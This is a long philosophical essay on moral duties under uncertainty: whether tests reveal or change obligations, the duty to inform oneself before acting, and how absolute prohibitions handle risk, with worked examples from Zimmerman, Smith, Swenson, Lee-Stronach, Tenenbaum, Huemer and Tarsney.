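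### Whether a test reveals a duty or changes it

One difficulty for the prospective view is that the test seems to change Jill's obligation, since she ought not to give A before the test but ought to afterwards. Graham has argued that people don't think about new information this way. When they learn more and change their minds, they take themselves to have discovered what they ought to have been doing all along. Spelman replies that people react this way mainly when they think they should have known already. A doctor who learns that someone has switched the labels on two syringes may well think that her duty has changed.

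According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the obvious reason a conscientious person gathers evidence is that she wants to know what she must do. But on the view in Zimmerman's 2014 book, her obligations already depend on the beliefs she is justified in holding, so she could learn her present obligations by discarding her unjustified beliefs, without looking at any new evidence. The reviewer accepts that Zimmerman can require people to change their obligations by inquiring, and objects only that this is not what they are trying to do.

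A prospectivist has a good answer to this. Jill tests because she wants John to get well, and he has better prospects if she tests than if she gives him B. She can have this reason even if there is no hidden duty to discover. People often take on new obligations for the sake of some good, for instance by making promises. Her duty to test and then give whichever drug proves to be the cure is also the same before and after the result comes in, and she only learns from the test how to carry it out.

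Kiesewetter also explains how a test can reveal a duty even if duties depend on evidence. He holds that an obligation concerning a later act depends on the evidence the person would have by then if they did everything they ought to do in the meantime. Given what Jill knows now, she ought to test. If she does, she will know that A is the cure by the time she has to treat John. So it is already true, before the test, that she ought to give him A afterwards. If she doesn't test, then when the time comes she ought to give him B.

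Kiesewetter developed this account to deal with advice. Suppose Jill's colleague Jack knows that A is the cure, and she asks him what she ought to do. The natural answer is "give A", but on the prospective view this seems false, since her evidence does not yet favour A. Zimmerman at first held that Jack would be justified in saying it anyway. He later proposed that Jill is really asking what she would be obliged to do if both of them did as they should in the meantime. Kiesewetter replies with a case in which Jack refuses to tell her. Jill knows that if Jack had behaved properly, she would now be obliged to give A or C. On Zimmerman's reading of her question, B is therefore certain to be wrong, yet a conscientious doctor would give B. Zimmerman had made the same kind of objection to the objective view. Kiesewetter proposes considering only what would follow if Jill herself did as she should.

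Dishonest advice is harder to handle. The review describes an adviser who knows that one of two options will be a disaster. If someone trusts the adviser, whichever option the adviser recommends will then have the higher expected value for that person, so even a malicious recommendation will be true. Mason can avoid this because she takes an adviser's "you ought to do this" to mean roughly that the adviser's evidence supports doing it, which makes the malicious recommendation false. But Kiesewetter objects that, on readings of this kind, the adviser and the person asking are no longer talking about the same thing. The objective view has a simpler account here, because it holds that there is one fact about what the person ought to do and that the adviser misreports it.

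### Smith's criticism

Smith argues that Zimmerman's argument from conscientiousness refutes Zimmerman's own view. In her example, a doctor named Harry has a patient, Renee, with a moderately serious tremor. He can do nothing or give one of two treatments. At worst, doing nothing would leave Renee with the tremor and without the use of a foot, which Smith values at −30. The treatments could leave her without the use of a hand, and Smith values their worst outcomes at −110 and −160. Harry has no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but doesn't give him the probabilities, and he has no way to get them.

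Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing rather than risk Renee's hand. Harry would then be doing what he knows is wrong on the prospective view, just as Jill does what she knows is wrong on the objective view. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we should replace the prospective view with one that needs less information, such as the rule of making the worst possible outcome as good as possible. But someone could then construct a similar case against that rule, and against each rule that replaced it. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's argument is faulty.

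Smith also asks what Jill should do if she is unsure which view of obligation is true. Suppose Jill is 99.998% confident in the objective view. In the original case, without the test, she should still give B. So a conscientious person may run a 99.998% risk of doing wrong, while according to Zimmerman she may never do what she believes is wrong. Smith sees no good reason to permit the first but forbid the second.

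In response, Zimmerman's 2014 book bases obligations only on the evidence that people have actually used, according to the review. Harry has not worked out any probabilities, so they don't determine his duty. This saves the argument, but suppose someone thinks for another minute and sees that their first conclusion ignored half their evidence. Zimmerman must then say that the conclusion was correct and that their duty has since changed. Mason prefers to give up the argument from conscientiousness. She ties rightness to what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, and accepts that people who fall short of this need a further, subjective "ought". Zimmerman had already conceded, according to the abstract of *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006), that there may be no very helpful answer to what people should do when they don't know what they ought to do.

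The cases of Jill and Harry stop being parallel once the two are able to inquire. On the probabilities that Smith imagines the colleague to have, doing nothing is worth −24 and one of the treatments is worth 7, so Harry's ignorance leaves Renee worse off by at least 31. If he could get those probabilities for free, Good's theorem would support asking for them, and he could know this without knowing any of them. The prospective view would therefore support his asking. On the objective view, by contrast, Jill's test remains wrong if it costs anything.

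### What the dispute changes in practice

Once an objectivist adds a sensible method for choosing under uncertainty, both sides will have Jill run the test. Part of their disagreement is about how to describe that choice. Mason would say that testing is right but not the best thing Jill could have done, and would replace talk of objective rightness with talk of what is best. Graham would say that testing is wrong but that a conscientious doctor would do it. Smith mentions the option of recognising both an objective and a subjective "ought". Zimmerman objects that Jill would still have to ask which one to act on. This objection is weaker if everyone agrees that the subjective "ought" is for making decisions and the objective one is for judging them in hindsight.

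Other differences are substantive. Suppose Jill skips the test, gives A on a hunch, and John recovers. On the objective view, she did what she ought to have done, though she deserves blame for how she did it. On the prospective view, she acted wrongly. The views also differ about rights, if people's rights correspond to others' obligations. The review notes that on Zimmerman's view, an innocent defendant has no right to an acquittal if the prosecution has made a compelling case in good faith, whereas an objectivist can say that the defendant still has that right.

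Prospectivists also have to decide which evidence counts, and their choice greatly affects the duty to investigate. If obligations depend on what a reasonable person in the same position would believe, someone who ignores an obvious warning can still violate the duty it points to. If they depend only on the evidence people have used, someone who has forgotten borrowing a book may have no obligation to return it, and someone who avoids looking may never acquire the duty that looking would have revealed. Any fault must then lie in the failure to look, and Smith argues elsewhere that some belief-based theories of duty cannot explain that fault.

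## The view that there is a moral duty to inform oneself

A driver who reverses without looking has neglected a duty, even if nobody was behind the car. Pongiglione calls such duties procedural epistemic obligations, a term from Rosen's *Skepticism about moral responsibility* (2004). They require people to take steps to learn about anything that might affect whether their conduct is permissible.

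The duty to inform oneself is a duty to take steps, not to know any particular thing. Elizabeth Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) explains that Rosen does not think people must take every precaution they could, and suggests instead that they should do what a "person of ordinary prudence" would do. A driver who checks the mirrors and looks over both shoulders has met this standard, even if a child is crouching out of sight below the window.

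Few people would deny that there are duties to inform oneself, but their source is harder to explain. It is hardest to explain for deontological theories, which hold that people have duties, such as keeping promises and not killing, that are not just a matter of producing the most good.

### Freestanding and derivative duties

A duty to inquire could be freestanding, meaning that people have it in its own right, or derivative, meaning that they have it because inquiring would help them fulfil their other duties. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, illustrates derivative duties with a trip to the airport. If you have to pick someone up at 9:30 and will only get there in time if you leave home before 8:45, you have a derivative duty to leave before then. On Pongiglione's account, the driver's duty to look is also derivative.

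Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, rejects freestanding duties to inquire because they are bad advice, are too vague, or have no rationale. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, gives the examples of a duty to question all one's beliefs, which would be bad advice, and a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree, which is too vague to help. A duty to inquire whenever one is unsure of the facts would be no better, because it would sometimes make the foreman pay for a sweep that could not change his decision.

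A derivative duty avoids these problems because how much inquiry it requires depends on the other duties at stake. But Smith argues that a derivative duty fails for another reason if those other duties depend on what people believe.

### Claire's choice and Devon's promise

Smith criticizes subjective deontological theories, such as those of the Oxford philosophers H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross. On an objective theory, people ought to keep their promises, while on a subjective theory they ought to do what they believe will keep them. The subjective duty is easier to fulfill, since people sometimes break a promise by accident but seldom fail by accident to do what they believe will keep it.

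Smith's main example is the original version of Lee-Stronach's layoff case. Claire, the manager, ought to lay off whichever of Max and Mina she believes is less productive. If she has no belief about that, the second-best choice is to lay off the more recent hire, who is Max. At present she has no belief about it. She correctly expects that an investigation would give her an accurate one, and that she will carry out whatever duty she then has. Clearly she ought to investigate. Smith argues that a subjective theory cannot explain why:

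1. If Claire has a duty to investigate, it is because she believes that investigating would lead her to produce more deontic value than not investigating. (Deontic value measures how much it matters morally that someone keeps or breaks a duty.)
2. Investigating would create a duty to lay off whichever employee she then believes is less productive. Not investigating would create a duty to lay off Max.
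3. Keeping a duty that one has created adds no deontic value, although breaking it takes some away.
4. Claire would keep whichever duty she created, so her deontic value would be 0 either way.
5. She therefore has no duty to investigate.

Subjective and objective theories differ on the second step. On an objective theory, Claire has a duty all along to lay off the less productive employee, and the investigation helps her fulfill it. On a subjective theory, she does not have that duty until she has the belief.

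Smith supports the third step with another example. Kate e-mails Devon to ask him to look after her cat next week, and Fred e-mails to ask him to look after his goldfish. Both can find someone equally good if he says no. Breaking a promise to look after the cat would be worse, so that promise is weightier, but this gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. If people gained deontic value by creating weighty duties and keeping them, he would have to choose the cat. He might even have to offer to look after Kate's children instead, or damage someone's property so that he could pay compensation. Smith concludes that breaking a promise has negative value, while keeping one has no value beyond what the act would have had without the promise.

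The argument assumes that Claire would do her duty whatever she found out. Suppose she suspects that she could not bring herself to lay Mina off if Mina turned out to be less productive. Investigating might then lead her to break a duty that she would not have had if she had stayed ignorant. In that case, a theory of this kind would count against investigating as well as failing to require it.

Smith takes all this as a reason to reject subjective deontological theories, not as permission to stay ignorant. Her 2018 book *Making Morality Work* proposes a two-tier alternative. According to the National Humanities Center's *Fellows' Books*, the upper tier is a theoretical account of what is right, and the lower tier is a set of practical guides for making decisions.

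### Swenson's reply

Swenson agrees with Smith about Devon but denies that Claire's case is similar. He compares a business owner who pays her employees a living wage with one who cannot, but who pays as close to it as possible. Both do what they ought to, but there is something regrettable about what the second does. Swenson explains this by associating each duty with a deontic ideal, which is what the duty would require of someone with no competing obligations and no limits on what they could do. He proposes that, other things being equal, an act has more deontic value the closer it comes to such an ideal.

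For layoffs, the ideal is to lay off the employee one believes is least productive. Claire can achieve it only if she investigates, since laying off the more recent hire is second best. For promises, the ideal is to keep all of one's promises, and Devon achieves it just as fully by looking after the goldfish as by looking after the cat. The weight of a promise matters only when someone cannot keep all their promises. If Devon had promised to look after both pets and could manage only one, he should choose the cat.

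This reply works even if keeping a created duty can never have positive value. Claire's informed layoff could be worth 0 and her uninformed layoff less than 0, even though she would keep a duty in both cases.

Ideals can also conflict. In another of Swenson's examples, Daisy's daughter is seriously ill. If Daisy researches clinics, she will find that the best one is far away, and she will then have to take her daughter there and break a promise to give a lecture. If she does no research, she may use the local clinic and keep her promise. Swenson says she should do the research, because in this case the ideal of caring for one's child matters more than that of keeping promises. He judges which ideal matters more by asking which it would be more regrettable to fall short of.

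Swenson adds that if someone intuitively has a duty to gather information, this is evidence for assigning deontic values in a way that explains the duty. This shows that a subjective theory can be consistent with a duty to investigate. But it doesn't help people who are unsure whether they have such a duty, because they would need to know that before they could assign the values.

One of Lee-Stronach's three objections to Swenson is that getting closer to an ideal is not always an improvement. If Claire could investigate only by violating her employees' privacy, she might come closer to the ideal for layoffs without acting more justly.

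Another objection is that regret may not produce a ranking of the options. Suppose Claire must choose between Max, Mina and a third employee, Manuel, and must consider their productivity, how many dependants they have, and fairness. Whatever she does will be regrettable in some respect. Swenson could reply that she should do whatever is least regrettable overall, but he gives no method for working out which option that is.

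The last objection is more serious. Claire's investigation may be only 99% or 60% accurate, and she cannot work out from Swenson's account whether it is still worth doing.

### Using degrees of belief

Lee-Stronach's own solution applies the value-of-information calculation to deontic value. Smith considers only people who have false beliefs or no belief, and sets aside those who are merely uncertain. But someone who has no belief about a question can still have a credence. For example, Claire doesn't believe that Max is less productive, or that Mina is, but she can be about equally confident of each.

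Smith objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. The principle is controversial because the same possibilities can often be divided in ways that give different probabilities. Lee-Stronach replies that Claire does not need an exact figure. If her credence that Max is less productive is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected deontic value of an uninformed layoff is between about −0.6 and −0.4, far below the roughly −0.01 she can expect after a 99% accurate investigation, so she ought to investigate.

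| Whose values | Investigate, then lay off the employee found less productive | Lay off Max without investigating |
|---|---|---|
| The assignment that Smith rejects | +2 | +1 |
| Smith's | 0 | 0 |
| Swenson's, if keeping a duty has no positive value | 0 | below 0 |
| Lee-Stronach's, in expectation | about −0.01 | about −0.5 |

Lee-Stronach claims to reach this result without disputing Smith's third step, but I doubt that the two fit together so easily.

 

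On Smith's version of the theory, if Claire lays off Max without investigating, she fulfills her only duty, so her act should be worth 0 whoever is less productive. Lee-Stronach values it at about −1 if Mina was in fact less productive. On this valuation, the facts determine how good or bad a layoff is, while Claire's credences determine what she may do. Deontologists have good reason to accept this division, but Prichard and Ross would have to give up part of their view to do so.

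The approach can also require people to check beliefs they already hold. If Claire is 80% confident that Mina is less productive, laying Mina off at once has an expected deontic value of −0.2, and the investigation is worth 0.19. Swenson's ideal does not require this check, because a manager who believes that Mina is less productive achieves the ideal by laying her off, even if the belief is careless.

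But if Claire is more than 99% confident, a 99% accurate investigation could not change her decision and so would have no value, even if her confidence came from office gossip. A theory can require her to investigate only if it uses the credences her evidence supports rather than her actual credences.

### When finding out is part of the duty

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks deontologists should not multiply moral values by probabilities at all. On the theories he defends, people who follow moral rules are not trying to maximize some quantity, so it is unclear what an expected amount of it would represent. Lee-Stronach cites the paper as a good reply to Smith's case against freestanding duties, but Tenenbaum thinks finding out is part of following the original rule, not a separate duty.

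His example is a rule that hosts should cook a vegetarian meal for a vegetarian guest. The rule cannot apply only to hosts who know their guest is vegetarian, because a host who loves meat could then escape it by not asking. A host who suspects that his guest is vegetarian, but has good reason to cook something else if she isn't, must therefore find out. Learning that she has always lived in Texas makes it likely that she eats meat but does not settle the question. Once she has told him whether she is vegetarian, also asking her friends would be a waste of time.

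Tenenbaum also imagines that he has promised his wife something and forgotten what it was. Yogurt is the most likely thing, but still not very likely. He ought to find out what he promised, but if he can't, he has no duty to buy yogurt just because that gives him the best chance of keeping his promise. If he forgot through no fault of his own, the duty to keep the promise lapses, although he may owe his wife an apology. If he forgot through negligence, he has arguably broken the promise already.

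People usually need to check more carefully when more is at stake, and Tenenbaum tries to explain this without probabilities. In his example, a man charges children to pet his llama, which he knows does not spit. He may let a girl pet it even if she hates being spat on. But if he learns that llama saliva would leave her in agonizing pain for the rest of her life, he may have to refuse, although he has learned nothing new about the llama. An expected-value theorist would say that the tiny risk of spitting now matters much more. Tenenbaum suggests that, with so much at stake, the man no longer knows that the llama won't spit. He leaves open why knowledge would depend on the stakes.

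This account works well when a single question would settle the matter, but less well when inquiry can only reduce the doubt. Claire's investigation would leave a 1% chance of error. If that is too high for her to know who is less productive, the rule about layoffs gives her no obvious reason to investigate. Yet cutting the chance of an unjust layoff from 50% to 1% is plainly worthwhile. Tenenbaum could appeal to separate rules about imposing risks on people. He also makes an exception when finding out would be too burdensome, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply that exception without comparing the burden to what is at stake and how likely it is.

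### To whom people owe an inquiry

The expected-value rule can show that the driver should look, but it does not identify anyone she wrongs if she doesn't. *Do Your Homework!*, a paper on the ethics of belief, does identify someone who is wronged by a failure to inquire. It defends a person's right that others inquire enough before they form beliefs that would damage that person's interests, such as reputation or relationships.

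One of its examples is Mark, who has an alcohol problem and has been sober for eight months. At a reception, a guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he gets home, his partner Maria smells the wine and concludes that he has been drinking. The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder hold that Maria's belief itself wrongs Mark. On the rights view, she wrongs him by making up her mind too soon. If he had told her he had been drinking, she would not have wronged him by forming the same belief.

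On this view, people can owe an inquiry that has no value for any decision. In another example, Jake, a security guard, comes to believe that Jada has stolen a purse. He dislikes his employer and would not stop her whatever he found out, so the information has no value for his decision. But he still owes it to Jada not to conclude that she is a thief without looking into it properly. He can meet this duty without giving anything up by leaving the question open, just as the driver can meet hers by leaving the car parked. Claire does not have this option, because she has to lay someone off.

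### When the cost of inquiring is an excuse

If the numbers in an expected-value calculation represent impartial moral importance, an hour of Claire's time counts the same as an hour of anyone else's. Deontologists need not accept this. Lee-Stronach notes that they can let personal burdens limit a person's obligation to do what would otherwise be best. How far such burdens should excuse people is disputed, especially when their purchases contribute to distant harms.

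Pongiglione describes several proposals. Bradford holds that the effort people must make depends on what is at stake, so if someone's ignorance will cause very serious harm, almost no amount of effort is too much to ask. Vanderheiden assigns the most demanding duties to states and firms, which can find out more than individuals can. Hartford tries to limit individuals' duties but concedes that the duties she arrives at demand too little.

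Bradford's proposal resembles the expected-value rule but, as Pongiglione states it, leaves out how likely the harm is. Pongiglione borrows an example in which a man flips his kitchen light switch and, through an obscure chain of causes, gives a stranger in New York a heart attack. The harm is serious, but nobody would expect him to investigate the switch before turning on the light. An expected-value theorist can explain this by the tiny probability of such a connection.

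Pongiglione's own answer puts the quality of the available information first and effort second. In 1958, a South African shopper named Samuel buys potatoes from Bethal, where farms brutally mistreat prison labourers. Few people know about this until a boycott attracts wide press coverage in 1959. If Samuel still buys the potatoes in 1960 without knowing about the mistreatment, he is more to blame than in 1958, even though he is no more aware that there is anything to find out.

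People who avoid information because they suspect what it would require of them have a weaker excuse. Licon argues in *You Oughta Know* that they can have a moral obligation to acquire the information if they are aware of it and rightly believe it would move them to act morally. In such cases, part of the burden of knowing is having to do what they ought to do anyway, and it would be odd if that counted in favour of ignorance.

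### Inquiry that wrongs someone

Investigating can itself wrong someone, as it would if Claire had to read her employees' private messages. On Lee-Stronach's figures, the investigation has a value of about 0.49. If each of the two breaches of privacy had a deontic value of −0.1, they would total −0.2, and she would still have to investigate. If each had a value of −0.3, they would total −0.6, which outweighs the 0.49, and she ought not to investigate.

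Lee-Stronach also suggests that the value of choosing by productivity may depend on respecting the employees' privacy. If so, an investigation that violates their privacy would not make the layoff more just by the full 0.49, so Claire cannot weigh that full amount against the breaches.

Tenenbaum gives a more extreme case. A host can find out whether his guest is vegetarian only by torturing her evil twin, who knows but refuses to say. His duty not to torture defeats his duty to serve the right meal, and therefore any reason to keep inquiring. A derivative duty to inquire has the same limit, since it can be no weightier than the duties it serves. When those duties are weighty enough, they may justify committing a lesser wrong to inquire. A foreman who can make sure a building is empty only by forcing a tenant's locked door should probably force it, unless an absolute prohibition protects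 privacy.

Claire's case is harder because the two employees' interests conflict. Max will lose his job if she doesn't look, so he has every reason to let her read his messages. Mina would want to refuse, since she is safe unless Claire looks. If Claire looked anyway, she would be violating Mina's privacy to carry out an inquiry she owes to Max.

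## Absolute prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

An absolute prohibition is a moral ban that no amount of good can outweigh. Kant thought people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. If an absolute prohibition protected privacy, it would be wrong for Claire to read her employees' private messages, however much she would learn from them. But people often don't know whether an act would break a prohibition. Claire might not know, for example, whether a shared account contains anything private.

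In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) argue that absolutists cannot deal with cases in which the facts are uncertain. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save them only by shooting him. The marksman's moral theory requires her to kill people who are deliberately attacking others, if nothing else will stop them, but absolutely prohibits killing someone who endangers others by accident. She can't tell whether the skier is acting deliberately.

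In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three possible answers. The prohibition might apply if there is any chance that the skier is innocent, only if he is certain to be innocent, or only if the probability that he is innocent is above some threshold. The second answer makes the prohibition pointless, because hardly anything is certain.

### Infinite weight

If a prohibition applies at any probability above zero, it is natural to give breaking it a value of minus infinity. Any act that might break it then has an expected value of minus infinity. A foreman who gives killing this value must call off the demolition if there is any chance that someone is inside, provided that calling it off carries no risk of killing anyone.

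If a theory assigns a value of minus infinity to violating a prohibition, any option that risks a violation also has an expected value of minus infinity. Usually every option carries some such risk. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, points out that the theory then permits everything, because all the options tie for best. It also makes checking pointless, since a sweep that cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.05% leaves the expected value of demolishing at minus infinity.

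Absolutists can avoid this by scoring each option twice, once for the probability of breaking the prohibition and once for everything else, and using the second score only to break ties. This makes reducing the risk matter, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would have to minimize it whatever else they had to sacrifice. Suppose the foreman's building is unsafe and has to come down, so he can't call off the job. On the original figures, he should stop after one sweep. The two-score theory requires the tenth sweep as much as the first, because it still lowers the chance of killing someone, and wages and delay matter only in a tie. He can stop only when another sweep would find nobody the earlier ones missed, or would itself endanger someone's life.

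Lee-Stronach defends the two-score theory but adds that people should ignore possibilities that are improbable enough. The cut-off in his illustration, odds of 1 to 99, would be too high for the foreman, who would ignore the possible occupant from the start and never sweep. But Lee-Stronach lets the cut-off vary with the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. People should use the cut-off that would do the most moral good if followed as a rule. With a cut-off at odds of 1 to 10,000, the foreman would sweep twice and stop. Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, similarly propose a notion of morally insignificant risk, so that Kantians can weigh material benefits against small risks to people's dignity.

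Other absolutists prohibit only intentional harm to the innocent, hoping that people can at least be certain of their own intentions. This would help the foreman, who isn't trying to kill anyone. But as Huemer observes, it doesn't help someone who intends to harm a person who might be innocent, and the marksman is in that position.

### Thresholds and combined acts

Suppose instead that the prohibition applies only when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%. If the skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, the marksman may shoot him. Now suppose there are two skiers, each about to kill a different group of ten, and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. She may shoot the first, and she may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so it seems that she may not shoot both. She can defend each shot separately if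 she fires twice, but killing both with one bullet would be a single act with a risk above the threshold.

It is sometimes unsurprising that two permissible acts are impermissible together. In Huemer's example, a bomb technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both will set it off. Cutting one wire changes what will happen if she cuts the other. The two skiers aren't connected in this way, and shooting one doesn't make the other more likely to be innocent.

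The marksman could apply the 5% threshold to the combined risk of all her acts. Huemer argues that this would rule out almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, or 1 in 20,000. A million convictions would still almost certainly include at least one innocent person, and could include 50. Applying the threshold to each juror's convictions separately doesn't help much. A juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of guilt in the next case, while a new juror needs to be only 95% sure. Two jurors with the same evidence about the same defendant would then have to investigate to different standards because one of them took a risk years ago.

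### The motive not to look

Thresholds also affect whether people want to know the facts. In the earlier case of the single skier with a 4% chance of being innocent, suppose the marksman can radio the ski patrol before she shoots, without any drawback. One time in ten, the patrol's answer would raise the chance that he is innocent to 40%, and otherwise it would lower that chance to zero. She is already permitted to shoot, so the answer could only remove that permission.

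The next table counts each life as 1, except that it leaves out the skier's life if he is a murderer.

| | Shoot now | Call first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing an innocent skier | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the ten die | 0% | 10% |
| Expected lives saved, minus innocent lives taken | 9.96 | 9 |

If the marksman wants to save as many lives as the prohibition allows, she has a motive not to call. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people choose the act with the highest expected value once they have the evidence. Even at a 40% risk, shooting has an expected value of 9.6 lives, but the threshold forbids it. Her motive not to call is awkward for an absolutist, since the call would eliminate the risk of killing an innocent person, which the prohibition is meant to prevent.

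A threshold can also give someone who only wants permission to act a reason to choose a worse test. Suppose the chance that the skier is innocent is 6%, so the marksman needs more evidence before she may shoot. A perfect test would identify him as a murderer 94% of the time. A worse test, which identifies every murderer but also mistakes four in five innocent skiers for murderers, would identify him as one 98.8% of the time. He would then have a 4.9% chance of being innocent, which is just under the threshold, so she could shoot.

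Fixed probability cut-offs for negligible risks have the same problem. They stop the foreman from sweeping forever, but someone whose risk is just below the cut-off has a reason to avoid any test that might raise the risk above it.

### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. They mean prohibitions based on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier has a 4% chance of being an innocent victim, and neither can object to the other's risk. So on their view the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two, and courts may convict large numbers of people as long as each defendant is unlikely enough to be innocent.

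The original problem returns when several risks fall on the same person. In one of Lee-Stronach's cases, a patient has three life-threatening conditions, each needing its own treatment. If each treatment carries an independent 4% risk of harming her, a doctor may give any one of them, but the risk that at least one of the three harms her is about 11.5%.

Huemer gives a more damaging example, with a threshold of 10%. A soldier can end a war, and save far more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in those cities faces a risk above 10%, so under this threshold he may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother.

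Applying the threshold to each person separately doesn't remove the motive not to look, because the single-skier case involves only one possible victim. It also creates a new motive. If the soldier looked at the screen and learned which city the computer had chosen, the risk to its residents would rise from 10% to 100%, and he would have to stop. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, finds it extremely implausible that people may kill some to save many only if they avoid learning who will die.

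### Stochastic dominance

To show that a threshold need not be arbitrary, Tarsney derives one from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. The heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2. Tarsney argues that there is never a good reason to choose a dominated option.

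In his main example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. Without a promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is worth plus infinity and breaking one minus infinity. If the probability of a promise is 0.5, painting dominates because it is as likely as the game to be worth at least 20 and more likely to be worth at least 5. At any lower probability, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates. This threshold of 0.5 falls to 0.4 if there is a one-in-three chance that the home team will lose and the game will be worth −10.

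In Tarsney's version, there is no way to reach Petunia. Suppose instead that a phone call would settle the question and the probability of a promise is 0.4.

| Option | Promised (0.4) | Did not promise (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |
| Call for free, then choose | +∞ | 20 |
| Call at a cost of 1, then choose | +∞ | 19 |

Making the free call dominates both painting and going straight to the game, so dominance requires it. The same is true of asking a less reliable source, if its answer could make painting dominate the game. Switching to painting would then be an improvement, so the person loses nothing by asking. Tarsney's principle therefore gives people no motive to avoid free evidence.

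A rule that only forbids dominated options requires very little investigation when gathering evidence lowers the value of the outcome. Suppose calling before going to the game lowers that value by 1. Calling then has only a 0.4 chance of being worth at least 20, while going without calling has a 0.6 chance. Neither option dominates the other, so the person may skip the call and take a 40% risk of breaking an absolute duty. The rule avoids endless checking, but it also lets people skip checks that they obviously ought to make.

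Tarsney concedes that a threshold of 0.5 seems much too high for serious prohibitions. A judge should not sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He answers that dominance sets only a minimum standard, and that absolutists can add stricter principles. He also claims that when people are uncertain enough, for other reasons, about the value of their options, dominance can bring the threshold close to zero.

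The argument also assumes that keeping a promise is infinitely good, not only that breaking one is infinitely bad. If keeping a promise adds no value of its own, as Holly Smith argues, painting is worth 5 whether or not there was a promise. The threshold then disappears, because the game has a better chance of being worth 20 unless the promise is certain. The assumption is harder to accept for killing, since it implies that the marksman would do something infinitely good just by not shooting an innocent skier.

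Tarsney proposes judging each choice in a combined act separately. If the marksman can shoot the two skiers separately, she makes two choices, even if she kills both with one bullet. If she can only shoot both or neither, she makes one choice, with a higher risk of killing an innocent person. So she may kill both with one bullet only if she could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks absolutists have no better option. If someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, it is hard to say why they may not do so a thousand times, which would kill ten innocent people on average and save ten thousand. It is then hard to say why they may not kill ten people they know to be innocent to save the same ten thousand. An absolutist has to reject one of these steps, but the choice of which one looks arbitrary.

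### Requiring reasonable checks first

Another proposal is that people may take a risk only after making reasonable checks, much as Tenenbaum's host must find out what his guest eats before cooking. This fits Tenenbaum's view that risk changes what kind of act someone performs. In another of his examples, a driver carrying food to a famine could save time by crossing farmland. If children often play there, he would be seriously endangering them, so he must not cross. During the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children out of the fields, he may have to cross, even though he can't be certain the fields are empty. An absolutist could similarly say that it is reckless to shoot the skier without making an available call, but not after the call brings a reassuring answer.

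This would remove the marksman's motive not to look, because she would have no permission to lose until she had called. It would also prevent endless checking, as long as there is some way to tell which checks are reasonable. Lee-Stronach complains that standards like "reasonable" often only restate the question. For example, the call takes no money or effort, but one time in ten it leads her to let ten people die. On average, one life is lost to remove a 4% chance of killing an innocent person. Someone who thinks killing is no worse than letting die would call this a terrible trade, while an absolutist might think the call plainly required. They can't decide whether the check is reasonable until they decide how much worse it is to kill than to let die.

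Requiring checks also does not settle how to handle the risk that remains afterwards. If each of two skiers still has a 4% chance of being innocent after every reasonable check, the marksman again needs a way to decide whether she may shoot both.

### Finite weights

Lazar and Lee-Stronach have shown that a prohibition can be absolute without having infinite weight if there is a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, and the total never exceeds 100. Killing an innocent person has a value of −1000, so nobody may knowingly do so, however many lives it would save. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* mentions the familiar case of killing one person for organs that would save five others. With these values, the killing would still be wrong if it saved five million. But a risk of up to 10% of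 killing an innocent person can be acceptable if the good at stake is large enough.

Finite values give sensible results about when to check and when to stop. Suppose killing an innocent person is worth −1000 and saving the ten people is worth 60. With a 4% chance that the skier is innocent, shooting has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. If the marksman calls first, she shoots only when the answer shows that the skier is a murderer, which happens nine times in ten. Her expected value is then 54, so the call is worth 54 − 20 = 34. The foreman's original figures still apply, so he has a reason to stop after one sweep.

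Combined acts are still a problem. If saving twenty people is worth 75, each shot is worth 20 when judged alone, but the two together are worth 75 − 80 = −5. Whether the marksman may shoot both depends on whether she should judge her acts one at a time or as a group. Lee-Stronach shows that neither answer works in general. If people always judged acts separately, they could make a donation more valuable just by paying it in instalments, because each instalment would count as the first. If they always judged acts as a group, their good deeds from long ago could change what they ought to do today.

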